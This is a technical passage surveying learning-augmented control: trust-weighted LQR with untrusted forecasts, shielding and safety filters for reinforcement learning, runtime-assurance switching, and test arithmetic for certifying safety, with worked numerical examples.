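Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) were the first to study this trade-off in control, in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*. They begin with a controller that satisfies both definitions but is not much use. It follows the forecast until the accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores it for the rest of the run. With a low enough threshold, the controller is 1-consistent and almost as robust as the best controller without forecasts, but it abandons any forecast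 that is slightly wrong.

An algorithm is smooth if its cost rises gradually with the forecast error. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that in some problems a designer can get smoothness only by giving up the best combination of consistency and robustness.

### A trust level between 0 and 1

The system in the 2021 paper is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

The disturbance w might be the energy that arriving cars draw from a charging station's battery. The penalty at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q weights distance from the target and R weights control effort. The controller receives forecasts ŵ of all the disturbances at the start, and an adversary may choose the actual disturbances.

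If there were no disturbances, the best action would be −Kx(t), for a matrix K that depends on A, B, Q and R. The λ-confident controller adds a term based on the forecast and weights it by a trust level λ between 0 and 1:

u(t) = −Kx(t) − λ(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P ŵ(τ).

The sum runs over all steps τ from t to the end of the run. P solves the Riccati equation, and F = A − BK describes how the system behaves under feedback alone. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary MPC, and when λ = 0 the controller does not use the forecast.

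In one dimension with A = B = Q = R = 1, the Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1. Then P is 1.618, K is 0.618 and F is 0.382, so the controller is

u(t) = −0.618x(t) − λ[0.618ŵ(t) + 0.236ŵ(t+1) + 0.090ŵ(t+2) + …].

Suppose the true disturbance is 1 at every step of a long run. A controller that knows this applies u = −1, keeps x at zero and pays 1 per step. If the forecast is a constant ŵ, the λ-confident controller settles at x = (1 − λŵ)/0.618 and pays 1 + 2.618(1 − λŵ)² per step. Its cost relative to the optimum is then:

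| Forecast (true value 1) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 42.9 | 213.1 |

Li and colleagues prove that the competitive ratio is at most

1 + min{O(λ²ε) + O((1−λ)²), O(1) + O(λ²)},

where ε measures the forecast error and O(·) hides constants that depend on the system. The two regimes come from two ways of splitting the same mistake, λŵ − w. It equals λ(ŵ − w) − (1−λ)w, so one part comes from the forecast's error and the other from not relying on it fully. This split gives the first regime, which is the useful one when ε is small. For large errors it is better to bound λŵ and w separately, and ε then drops out.

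That second limit is finite only because the paper assumes bounded forecasts. In the last row of the table, raising the forecast from 10 to 20 would more than quadruple the cost at λ = 1. A designer should therefore cap each forecast at the largest physically possible value before the controller uses it.

### Why near-term accuracy matters most

With λ = 1, an error in the forecast for k steps ahead changes the present action by 0.618 × 0.382^k times the error. That is 62% of the error for the immediate disturbance, 24% for the next one and 0.5% for one five steps ahead. Improving the forecast five steps ahead would help very little here, because the controller can respond several more times before that disturbance arrives.

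The paper's error measure accounts for this:

ε = Σ_t ‖Σ_(τ≥t) (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P e(τ)‖²,

where e(τ) = ŵ(τ) − w(τ). The preprint prints e(t) inside the inner sum. This must be a misprint, because each future error needs its own weight, and only e(τ) matches the formula for the action.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* that the forecast horizon MPC needs grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. In the one-dimensional example, ignoring everything k or more steps ahead adds at most 2.618 × 0.382^(2k) to the loss per step. A four-step forecast keeps the total added loss below 2.618 over 1,000 steps, and an eight-step forecast does the same over a million.

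The weights shrink this quickly because feedback leaves only 38% of any deviation after one step. If control effort is penalized 100 times as heavily (R = 100), the controller acts more gently and F rises to 0.905. An error five steps ahead then has 61% as much effect as an immediate one, and the effect takes 47 steps instead of 5 to fall below 1%. A wrong action also matters for longer, since 90% of the displacement remains after one step. A large battery with a small charger behaves more like this second system, so it needs good forecasts many hours ahead.

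### Learning the trust level from past errors

The best λ depends on how good the forecast is, which nobody knows beforehand. The self-tuning controller therefore recalculates λ at every step, choosing the value between 0 and 1 that would have minimized the control objective on the disturbances seen so far.

With a constant forecast of 10, this rule chooses λ = 0.1, and the cost falls to the optimum. The forecast is badly inaccurate but easy to correct. *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* similarly distinguishes a forecast's accuracy from its prediction power, which it defines as the reduction in control cost from making the best use of the forecast. A forecast that always has the wrong sign would be equally easy to correct with a negative λ, but the self-tuning rule can't choose one, so it can only ignore the forecast, and the cost is 3.6 times the optimum.

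The bound for the self-tuning controller is

1 + O(ε)/(Θ(1) + Θ(ε)) + O(μ_Var),

where Θ(·) marks terms of a fixed order of size. The middle term levels off as ε grows, so a very bad forecast does limited damage. The last term depends on how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time, and it can be important, because the rule gives the whole past equal weight. Suppose the forecast is perfect for 1,000 steps, and then predicts −1 while the true value stays at 1. After 100 bad steps λ is still about 0.82, and the controller is paying almost ten times the optimum. It takes about 1,000 bad steps for λ to reach zero. A forecaster that works for months and then breaks is exactly the case an operator worries about, and this rule handles it slowly.

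Li and colleagues tested the self-tuning controller on three simulated problems. The first two were moving a robot along a path in the plane and charging electric cars through a battery, the latter with both synthetic and recorded daily demand. On these, the controller did nearly as well as the best of several fixed trust levels, chosen in hindsight for each level of error. It also performed well on the third, the cart-pole problem, although that system is nonlinear and the theorem does not cover it.

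A single trust level is coarse when the disturbance has several causes, such as weather and customer demand. In *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions*, Li, Liu and Yue propose DISC, a policy that learns its confidence parameter when the disturbance consists of hidden components.

### Constraints and nonlinear systems

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems with constraints. It mixes the learned forecast with a nominal one, such as zero, and gives the mixture to an MPC planner. To update λ, the controller takes the forecast from k steps ago, the latest one whose whole window it can check, and moves λ slightly in the direction that would have reduced that forecast's error. Older accurate forecasts therefore count for less than under the 2021 rule, and the variation term disappears from the bound.

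The general bound includes the term ab/(a+b), where a and b are the squared errors of the learned and nominal forecasts, weighted by their effect on the action. This term is never larger than the smaller of a and b, so one good forecast is enough to keep it small. The formula is slightly too low, because for two identical forecasts it gives half their error, and no mixture of them can have a smaller error than either one. Doubling the term corrects this, and one good forecast is still enough.

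For linear systems, Li also proves a limit that no controller can beat, and it matches his bound up to constant factors. Those constants can be large. In the one-dimensional example, with disturbances known only to lie between −1 and 1 and a five-step forecast, the bound after 200 steps, the length of the paper's experiments, is 68 times the optimal cost even if the forecasts are perfect. It takes about 90 million steps to fall to 1.1 times. The theorem is good evidence that the method has no hidden weakness in the long run, but an operator can't use the bound to plan for actual costs.

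The experiments are more encouraging, although all the forecast errors were artificial. A simulated robot followed a looping path while an attacker corrupted its forecasts on two of every five steps during the middle third of the run. Ordinary MPC became unstable. The new controller's trust level dropped almost to zero, and its total cost was the lowest of the four controllers tested. On a nonlinear model of a robot arm, the new controller also had smaller cost spikes during a similar attack.

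Li's earlier thesis, *Learning-Augmented Control and Decision-Making* (2023), uses real energy data and mixes a learned policy's actions with those of a simpler model-based controller. Mixing actions is riskier than scaling a forecast. The λ-confident controller keeps its feedback term −Kx whatever λ is, but a mixture of two stable feedback laws can be unstable. In the switching example, one controller sets the next q to 2p and the other sets the next p to 2q, and each sets the remaining number to zero. Averaging the two controllers makes the next p equal to q and the next q equal to p, so the error never dies out. If the factor were 3 instead of 2, the error would grow by half at every step.

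The thesis therefore adapts λ using a method that provably keeps the system stable. It tests the method on the cart-pole and on car-charging sessions recorded before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, when working from home changed people's charging habits. The charging data are a useful test because they contain a real shift that nobody designed to suit the method.

### A low bill can hide a violation

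None of these cost ratios limits the state at any particular moment. In the one-dimensional example, a single wrong action of size z adds 2.618z² to the total cost. Over 10,000 steps the optimal cost is 10,000, so a controller with a competitive ratio of 1.1 can add up to 1,000 to it. One action that is wrong by 19.5 stays within that allowance, but it pushes the state 19.5 units from its target, which would far exceed a hard limit of 2 units.

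Li's 2025 method includes hard constraints, but its feasibility proof relies on the very strong assumption that if an action keeps the state within its limits under one possible disturbance, it does so under all of them. The paper's own robot arm does not satisfy this assumption. The arm's position must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, and the disturbance adds to that position, so an action that brings the arm to exactly 0.2 under one disturbance takes it past the limit under a slightly larger one.

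A designer can make the assumption true by restricting the planner to actions that are safe under every possible disturbance. The trust rule then chooses among those actions, so λ can affect cost but not safety.

Water pumping is a natural example. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies it because pumps use so much energy. Suppose a tank must hold between 20 and 100 m³, customers draw at most 15 m³ an hour, and the pump can add up to 20 m³ an hour. If the tank holds L m³ at the start of an hour, the pump must add at least 35 − L m³ in case demand is at its highest, and at most 100 − L m³ in case there is none. The pump can meet both conditions for every L between 20 and 100.

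Suppose the tank holds 25 m³, the forecast demand is 3 m³ and electricity will be cheaper in an hour. The forecast-based plan is to wait, but the safe set requires 10 m³ of pumping. If demand turns out to be 14 m³, the tank ends the hour at 21 m³ instead of the 11 m³ it would hold without pumping. If the forecast was right, the operator has paid the higher price for 10 m³ of pumping.

The cost guarantee does not count the cost added by the cautious limits, because the perfectly informed controller used for comparison is subject to the same limits. Learning works as before, since the rule updates λ from forecast errors, not from the actions the limits allowed.

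The maximum demand must not come from the forecast whose errors it is supposed to cover. It must also include everything the system supplies, including fire hydrants. If hydrants can draw 40 m³ an hour, no controller can hold the tank's level with a pump that supplies 20 m³ an hour. To last through a two-hour fire, the tank would need a normal minimum of at least 40 m³.

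## Safe reinforcement learning around a verified controller

The water tank's controller learns one number, λ, and picks only pumping rates that are safe whatever the demand turns out to be. The same arrangement can include a learner with a much larger task. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect more reward over time. The agent needs no model of the machine, but it learns that an action is bad by taking it, which is unacceptable when the action could make a car collide.

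Engineers can use a reinforcement learning agent to propose actions that a verified layer filters, to train the predictor according to how well the whole system performs, or to decide when to switch to the fallback controller. Filtering has the strongest safety argument because the verified layer's safety proof can hold while the agent is still learning.

### Filtering what the agent proposes

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this field formally constrained reinforcement learning. Its best-known method is shielding. A shield is a table of the actions allowed in each state, or an automaton if the safety rule depends on past events. The agent may choose only allowed actions. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes an action as safe if it leads to a state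 from which some policy can still keep the system safe. Finding these actions requires a model of the plant and can take a lot of computation.

During operation, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that ends in an invariant set and whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. It then applies that first action. A filter based on a control barrier function checks only that the action does not make the function fall too fast.

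All three proofs require the present state, exactly or within a known bound, but they differ in the information they require about the future. A shield needs to be given every state that could follow each action. A predictive filter needs bounds on disturbances and on other people's movements for the length of its plan. A barrier-function filter needs only the present rate of change, but someone must first find a valid barrier function, which is hard if the dangerous areas are not known beforehand.

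Some shields allow actions with a small risk. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) allow an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps is at most p, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. They prove that the chance of reaching an unsafe state over n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided the shield receives the true state and always allows at least one action. With p = 0.1 and 30 steps, this limit is 96%. To lower it to 1%, p must be about 0.0003. Looking further ahead when building the shield does not improve the limit.

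### When the shield has the wrong state

Suppose a car can be in the left, middle or right third of its lane. The shield allows any steering in the middle, but only steering right when the car is on the left and only steering left when it is on the right. If the car is on the right but the predictor outputs "left", the shield allows only steering right, so the car leaves the lane even if the agent would have correctly steered left without the shield.

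Scarbro and colleagues replace the single reading with a conformal set of possible states and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. If the set is "middle or right", the car steers left, which is safe in both. If the set is "left or right", no action is safe in both, so the car has no allowed action.

They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot in place of a taxiing aircraft, with a camera network that sorted its position and heading into 15 states. Raising the coverage of the sets from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. The robot completed more runs at 95% than with a shield that used the network's best guess, but fewer at the two higher levels. Part of the apparent gain in safety at those levels came from runs in which the robot had stopped moving.

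The coverage figure also depends on where the robot goes, but the team took its calibration images at random places on the taxiway. They suggest recalibrating on runs of the shielded system, and leave to future work whether this restores the guarantee.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, remove this dependence by estimating how often the network gives each reading in each true state. A new policy changes how often the robot is in each state, but not how the network reads that state. Each rate is estimated as a range because the number of labelled images is limited, so the shield also calculates a range for the probability that the robot is in each state.

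Their worked example has two states, which could be a car that is far enough from an obstacle to cruise and one that is too close. Before the next image, the probability of "far enough" is between 40% and 60%. The network then reports "far enough", a reading it gives 70% to 90% of the time when it is true and 20% to 40% of the time when it is false. The lowest probability consistent with these ranges is

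0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and the highest is 87%. A shield that requires 60% therefore blocks cruising. With the midpoint of each range, the answer would be 73% and the shield would allow it. (A real car would need a much higher threshold.)

The ranges shrink slowly with more data. Fifteen states and 15 readings give 225 rates. For 95% confidence in all the ranges at once, each can have only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. If the network never mistook one state for another in 100 images, the upper limit on the rate of that mistake would still be 8.7%.

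Scarbro and Mangal report better safety than existing methods across four simulated problems. The version with a guarantee was practical only on the smaller problems, while a faster version based on sampling handled larger ones without the same guarantee. Both versions assume that the plant's behaviour is known exactly. The guarantee also requires the network's true error rates in operation to lie within the estimated ranges, so it can fail in conditions, such as fog, that were absent from the labelled images.

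### A learned filter for crowds

Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, filter the actions of a robot that moves among other agents. One network forecasts the others' positions over the next seven steps of 0.1 s, and conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast. The filter is a second network that receives the path the robot's own policy would take and outputs seven actions that should keep the robot near that path but outside every region. The robot applies the first action and repeats the process.

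The team used 10,000 simulated runs to train each network and 1,000 more for calibration. It tried the filter with GA3C, a learned policy, and with the ORCA avoidance rule. These are the results for 1,000 runs with four other agents:

| Controller | Collisions | Timed out | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
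| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter removed 80% of GA3C's collisions and made its trips about 10% longer. A second filter, trained with Gaussian error ranges instead of conformal ones, took 10.1 s. The paper claims 67% fewer timeouts for ORCA, but this table shows a 44% drop. Unfiltered ORCA also had fewer collisions than filtered GA3C, so a designer who cares mainly about collisions might not choose the learned policy.

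The guarantee of the prediction regions does not extend to the filter. In the planner of Lindemann and colleagues, an optimiser had to keep the path outside the regions or report that it could not. Here, training only penalises entering a region, and the network may still enter one in a situation it handles badly. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a filter that meets the constraints. A designer could restore part of the guarantee with little computation by checking each proposed plan and triggering the fallback if the plan fails. With four agents and seven steps, each check means comparing 28 distances.

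The method divides the 1% failure probability by the 80 steps of a run, so it needs at least 7,999 calibration runs to produce a finite region, and the team had only 1,000. The experiments must therefore have used a higher failure probability, so the 1% collision rate in testing does not follow from the theorem, even though it equals the target.

### Verified monitoring during learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) takes the list of allowed actions directly from a safety proof. Such a proof usually covers several actions in each state but doesn't rank them, and the agent learns to choose among them. ModelPlex, the tool that compares a machine's motion with the proved model, generates one check that the last change of state fits the model and another that a proposed action is among those the proof allows.

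While the motion fits the model, the agent may take only allowed actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that an agent restricted this way never enters an unsafe state, regardless of how it learns or how much it has learned. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state. If a camera's distance readings were always 4 m too high, they would still pass the motion check, and the agent would choose among the actions allowed at the wrong distance.

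They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can speed up, slow down or hold its relative speed. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states:

| Training | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, monitored | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 steps, unmonitored | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 steps, monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
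| 100,000 steps, unmonitored | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored agent learned faster. After 1,000 steps, it followed the car ahead steadily from more starting states than the other agent did after 100,000. But it still braked too much and lost the car from 96% of the starting states. According to the text, monitoring reduced these cases, but in the table there are more than five times as many with monitoring as without it.

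If the motion does not fit the model, the algorithm lets the agent take any action, because a proof about a false model does not show that the actions it lists as safe really are. To test this, Fulton and Platzer occasionally moved the cars two units closer together, with 5% probability. The monitored policies crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, compared with more than 10,500 for the unmonitored ones. When the probability was 50%, crashes rose to 41. Rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model reduced this to 34.

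These disturbances were brief, and the model was right again afterwards. If the brakes had permanently lost half their force, the agent would have had to learn to drive with them by trial and error, with no protection. A fallback controller verified for weak brakes would then be a better choice. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer describes a next step that uses several models instead of one. An action is then safe if it is safe under every model that the observations have not ruled out, provided the true model is among them.

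### Can the safety layer come off after training?

A safety layer can make learning faster as well as safer. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) explains that a shield helps when rewards are rare because it makes the agent's runs longer. An agent that crashes after ten steps seldom reaches the goal, so it learns little about how to get there. This benefit requires the shield's model to contain the same possible transitions as the real system.

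Scarbro and colleagues write that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, while Miller and colleagues say that it must always stay in place. Whether the shield can be removed depends on what the agent experienced when the shield intervened.

Suppose the braking car's agent earns a point for every metre it travels towards the obstacle, and the layer silently replaces cruising with braking at 50 m. "Always cruise" then earns as much as any other policy, because the layer does the braking. Without the layer, the same policy drives the car into the obstacle at 20 m/s. If the layer instead removes cruising from the agent's options, the agent has to choose braking itself, but it never learns what cruising would have led to. Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. The entry for an action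 the agent has never tried stays at its arbitrary starting value, which determines whether the agent picks that action once the layer is gone.

Penalising the agent for each intervention gives it an incentive to stay away from the boundary by itself. However, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* warns that an agent that keeps exploring after training may still violate safety. The reward may also cover a different goal, such as arriving with enough fuel, and leave collision avoidance to the shield alone.

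Depending on the layer is risky even if the layer is kept. Suppose it fails in one of every 10,000 approaches to an obstacle, independently of everything else. An agent that relies on it at every obstacle crashes once in 10,000 approaches, while an agent that needs it only once in 1,000 approaches crashes once in ten million.

### Constraints met only on average

Much of reinforcement learning uses a weaker idea of safety, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions per run, below a limit. The limit applies to the average over all runs, so, as with a 99% error bound, an agent can meet a limit of 0.01 collisions per run even if all its collisions happen in the rain.

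Also, the limit applies only to the finished policy, not to training. If the collision rate falls steadily from 50% to 1% over 10,000 training runs, the agent collides in about 2,550 of them. That is acceptable in a simulator, but the finished policy then has to work on a real machine that differs from the simulator. A shield with a correct model and a correct state protects the system from the first training step, even if the agent chooses randomly among the allowed actions.

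### Training the predictor through the controller

Predictor training usually reduces average error, which gives a 4 m error at 200 m the same weight as a 4 m error at 50 m. Training through the controller instead keeps the controller fixed, feeds it the predictor's output, and adjusts the predictor to reduce a penalty based on the result of the whole run. Errors that do not change the controller's command add nothing to this penalty, so the predictor becomes more accurate where its errors would affect the command.

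Let ŷ be the predictor's output, u = g(ŷ) the controller's command and J the loss for the run. A small change in ŷ changes J at a rate of dJ/du times dg/dŷ. The braking car's command is either "cruise" or "brake", so dg/dŷ is zero except at the threshold, and ordinary gradient training doesn't change the predictor. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the prediction as an action. It adds small random changes to the predictions and makes the changes that led to better runs more likely.

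Training the predictor to minimise the total penalty for the car's behaviour can undo the controller's margin. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each metre that the car stops early and 1,000 for a collision, and the error in the predicted distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 m. The expected penalty is lowest when the car allows 6.5 m for error. If the controller has a 5 m margin, the predictor learns to report 1.5 m less than its best estimate. If the designer sets the margin at 8 m, the predictor learns to report 1.5 m more than its best estimate. The proof about the controller still holds, but this learned bias removes 1.5 m of the 8 m margin.

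A designer can prevent this by making the input contract a separate requirement that training may not violate to improve its objective. After training stops, the designer also needs to calculate a new error bound for the predictor from fresh runs of the complete system, including any safety layer. If the predictor keeps learning in service, that bound does not cover the updated network.

### Learning when to switch

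A decision module that switches to the fallback too early wastes the primary controller. Miller and colleagues trained a network to make this choice, with a reward of 1 for each step under the primary controller and a large penalty for violating safety. They prove how large the penalty must be. If the greatest reward per step is r, later rewards shrink by a factor γ per step and the plant has n states, a penalty of

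r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

outweighs everything the agent could earn in a run. The best policy under this reward is then safe, if any safe policy exists.

For a plant with a million states and γ = 0.995, this penalty has more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced n, the number of states, with the length of a run, which gives a penalty of about 1,485 for 400 steps. This is large enough when every action has one definite result, but with random disturbances, an agent could accept a 0.1% risk of an immediate violation to gain two more steps with the primary controller. The theorem's version for random systems divides the penalty by the probability of the least likely path, which can again make the penalty too large to use.

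The team compared the network with a fixed rule that uses reachability analysis to check where the primary controller could take the vehicle. The table gives the share of time the primary controller was in charge, averaged over 100 random trials:

| Task | Learned rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following a leader past an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
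| Aircraft following a leader near buildings | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule violated safety in these trials, but the results for each task are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The learned rule was also much faster, taking about 4 ms per decision for the aircraft, while the other rule took more than 170 ms. The learned rule did worse in two of the three tasks with obstacles, and Miller and colleagues conclude that training had found a safe policy in those two tasks but not the best one. The theorem covers only the best policy, so the only evidence that the trained network is safe comes from tests.

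*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a simpler rule that engineers can inspect. Its fallback cuts the power of a six-rotor drone and opens a parachute. The decision to do so depends on a weighted sum of a few quantities, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the distance and direction to the edge of its permitted area. The penalty is 1 for leaving the area and α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside, opening it gives a lower expected penalty when the chance of leaving would otherwise exceed α. This makes the tradeoff explicit but does not guarantee safety.

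Training such a rule is hard because opening the parachute is irreversible. If the agent picks a random action in 1% of steps, and half of those actions open the parachute, more than 99% of 1,000-step flights end with the parachute open, and the agent hardly ever completes a mission. Lazarus and colleagues therefore had to change how the agent explores. They report that the learned rule consistently outperformed one designed by hand.

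A learned switching rule gives up one advantage of the Simplex architecture, the freedom to update the primary controller without retraining or retesting the rule. Part of the rule's gain comes from training it on the primary controller's behavior. For example, it can let that controller briefly leave the fallback's invariant set if the controller has always come back. After an update, the controller may not come back, so the team has to train and test the rule again. A designer who adds a hard check that the system never leaves the invariant set can update the primary controller freely, but loses that part of the gain.

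## Testing, certifying and learning from failures in service

Before a system goes into service, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough as a whole. By then the team has a proof about the controller, a measured error bound for the predictor, detection results for the monitor, and a proof or tests for the fallback. Each piece of evidence covers one part under its own assumptions. The team needs an argument that connects these pieces, and has to revise it whenever a part changes or fails.

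### Connecting the evidence

If the proofs about the controller and the fallback are correct, harm during a run requires at least one of three events:

- An assumption about the machine or its surroundings is false, for example because the brakes are weak.
- The predictor breaks its input contract and the monitor raises no alarm in time.
- The monitor raises an alarm and the fallback fails.

In every other case, the verified controller had valid inputs throughout or the fallback took over in time and worked. Therefore

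P(harm) ≤ P(false assumption) + P(contract broken, no timely alarm) + P(alarm, fallback fails).

The sum is valid even if the events are related, because adding the probabilities never understates the chance that at least one happens. The last term also includes false alarms. If the monitor raises an alarm in 2% of runs and the fallback fails in one of every 10,000 runs it takes over, this term is two in a million.

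Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to check the switching part of such an argument. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and G a condition from which the fallback is safe. Their rule requires three proofs:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. From any safe state, the untrusted controller keeps S true between checks and never reaches a state where both M and G are false.
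3. From any state where G holds, the fallback keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The whole system then always satisfies S. The untrusted controller can remain a black box, apart from physical limits such as a maximum speed.

In one example, two drones meet head-on and the fallback moves one of them sideways. They must stay D metres apart, either along the route or across it. Moving D metres sideways with acceleration A takes √(2D/A) seconds, and each drone flies at up to V, so the untrusted controller may stay in charge only while the gap is more than

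D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D = 10 m, A = 5 m/s² and V = 10 m/s, the gap must be more than 52 m if the monitor checks every 0.1 s and more than 70 m if it checks every second.

In another example, a drone follows a second one and brakes if it gets too close. The printed threshold gets smaller as the checks become less frequent, when it should get larger. If the follower is 10 m/s faster, brakes at 5 m/s² and checks once a second, the threshold is 7.5 m beyond the minimum separation. It needs to be 20 m beyond, because the follower can close 10 m before the next check and another 10 m while it brakes. A machine-checked proof covers only the formula inside it, so a team that copies a threshold from a paper into its software has to check it again.

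The rule also assumes that M describes the real state. If the monitor computes M from the predictor's output, the argument has the same gap as the controller's proof.

### Why multiplying failure rates is wrong

The second term in the sum is the probability that the predictor and the monitor fail together. Multiplying their failure rates underestimates this probability if the failures share a cause, such as heavy snow, which can disable both a camera and a radar.

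The underestimate can be large even if the two fail independently within each kind of weather, as in this example:

| Weather | Share of runs | Predictor breaks contract | Monitor misses it | Undetected violations per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Rain | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 60% | 300 |

There are 303 undetected violations per million runs, nearly all of them in fog. Multiplying the predictor's average failure rate of 0.064% by the monitor's 1.8% gives only about 12.

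The correct calculation multiplies the predictor's failure rate by the share of those failures that the monitor misses, which here is 47%. Measuring that share requires running the predictor and the monitor on the same cases. Testing them on separate datasets provides no evidence about how often they fail together, however large the datasets are.

The failures must also include some that result from the suspected shared causes, such as fog. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures in fog, the team needs about 300 foggy cases in which the predictor broke its contract, and the monitor must catch them all. At the rates in the table, random driving would take about 600,000 runs to produce that many cases.

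Using different designs for the two parts removes some shared causes of failure. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cite experience with digital control in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared causes is a software fault present in every identical copy, and diverse designs are the established defence. But two differently designed networks that learned from the same clear-weather images may both fail in fog, where a radar is a better choice.

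### How many test runs are enough

Testing the complete system avoids having to model these connections. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/N.

A team that sees no failures in N runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the limit rises to 4.7/N and the team needs 47,000 runs, and with two failures it needs 63,000.

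To be likely to pass such a test, a system must be much better than the limit. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 1 in 285,000.

A simulator can complete 30,000 one-minute runs in 500 hours, or in ten hours if the runs are split across 50 computers. But aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of large airliners to be "extremely improbable", which is usually taken to mean about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by 10,000 aircraft, and the engineers would replace the software long before then.

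As with calibration runs, the test runs must be independent. A team that repeats each of 100 road scenes 300 times with different sensor noise has 30,000 runs but only 100 scenes. If the danger comes from unusual scenes, the result supports a limit of about 3%, not 0.01%.

After any change to the system, the count of test runs must restart from zero. Suppose a team fixes a fault after each failed test and repeats the test, but the true failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51%. The team should set the number of attempts in advance or require more runs for each new attempt.

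The earlier decomposition can reduce the number of test runs. Suppose the team wants to show that undetected contract violations occur in at most 1 in 20,000 runs. Testing this directly takes about 60,000 runs. The team can instead show that the predictor breaks its contract in at most 0.1% of runs and that the monitor misses at most 5% of those violations. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence, this takes about 3,700 runs without a violation and 72 violations that the monitor catches. Since the first set contains no violations, the team has to cause the 72 deliberately. The smaller test supports the 1 in 20,000 limit only if these violations resemble the ones that will happen in service. For example, adding 6 m to a clear-weather reading would not reproduce fog's effect on the monitor.

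### Certifying complete runs

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) apply the same arithmetic to a system that switches between a potentially unsafe primary controller and a fallback. The fallback is a learned policy without a proof, trained together with a function that estimates how safe the system would remain if the fallback took over.

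The estimate of the fallback controller's safety may be too optimistic. In the first stage, the method therefore measures how much the estimate exceeds the safety that the fallback actually achieves on 10,000 calibration states, and uses conformal prediction to calculate a correction. In operation, the system predicts the next state under the primary controller and subtracts the correction from that state's estimated safety. If the result is zero or less, the system switches to the fallback.

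Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the correction changes when the system switches, so the calibration states may no longer represent the ones it visits. In the second stage, the team runs the finished system from N starting states drawn as they would be in service, and counts the k runs that enter a forbidden state. Its probability of completing a new run safely then has the distribution

Beta(N − k, k + 1).

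With no failures, the lower 95% limit of this distribution is 0.05^(1/N), or about 1 − 3/N, which is the same answer that ordinary test arithmetic gives. The paper's proof sets its allowed failure probability after counting k, which the usual conformal guarantee does not permit. The lower limit is still valid for any k because it equals the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. The method's useful contribution is to count complete runs of the final system, including all its switching.

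The paper's highway experiment shows why component calibration is not enough. A simulated car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The primary controller, which did not try to avoid either, hit a vehicle or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. The team trained five fallbacks that differed only in their random starting values. After calibration with an allowed failure probability of 6%, the violation rate was 2% with the best fallback and 22% with the worst.

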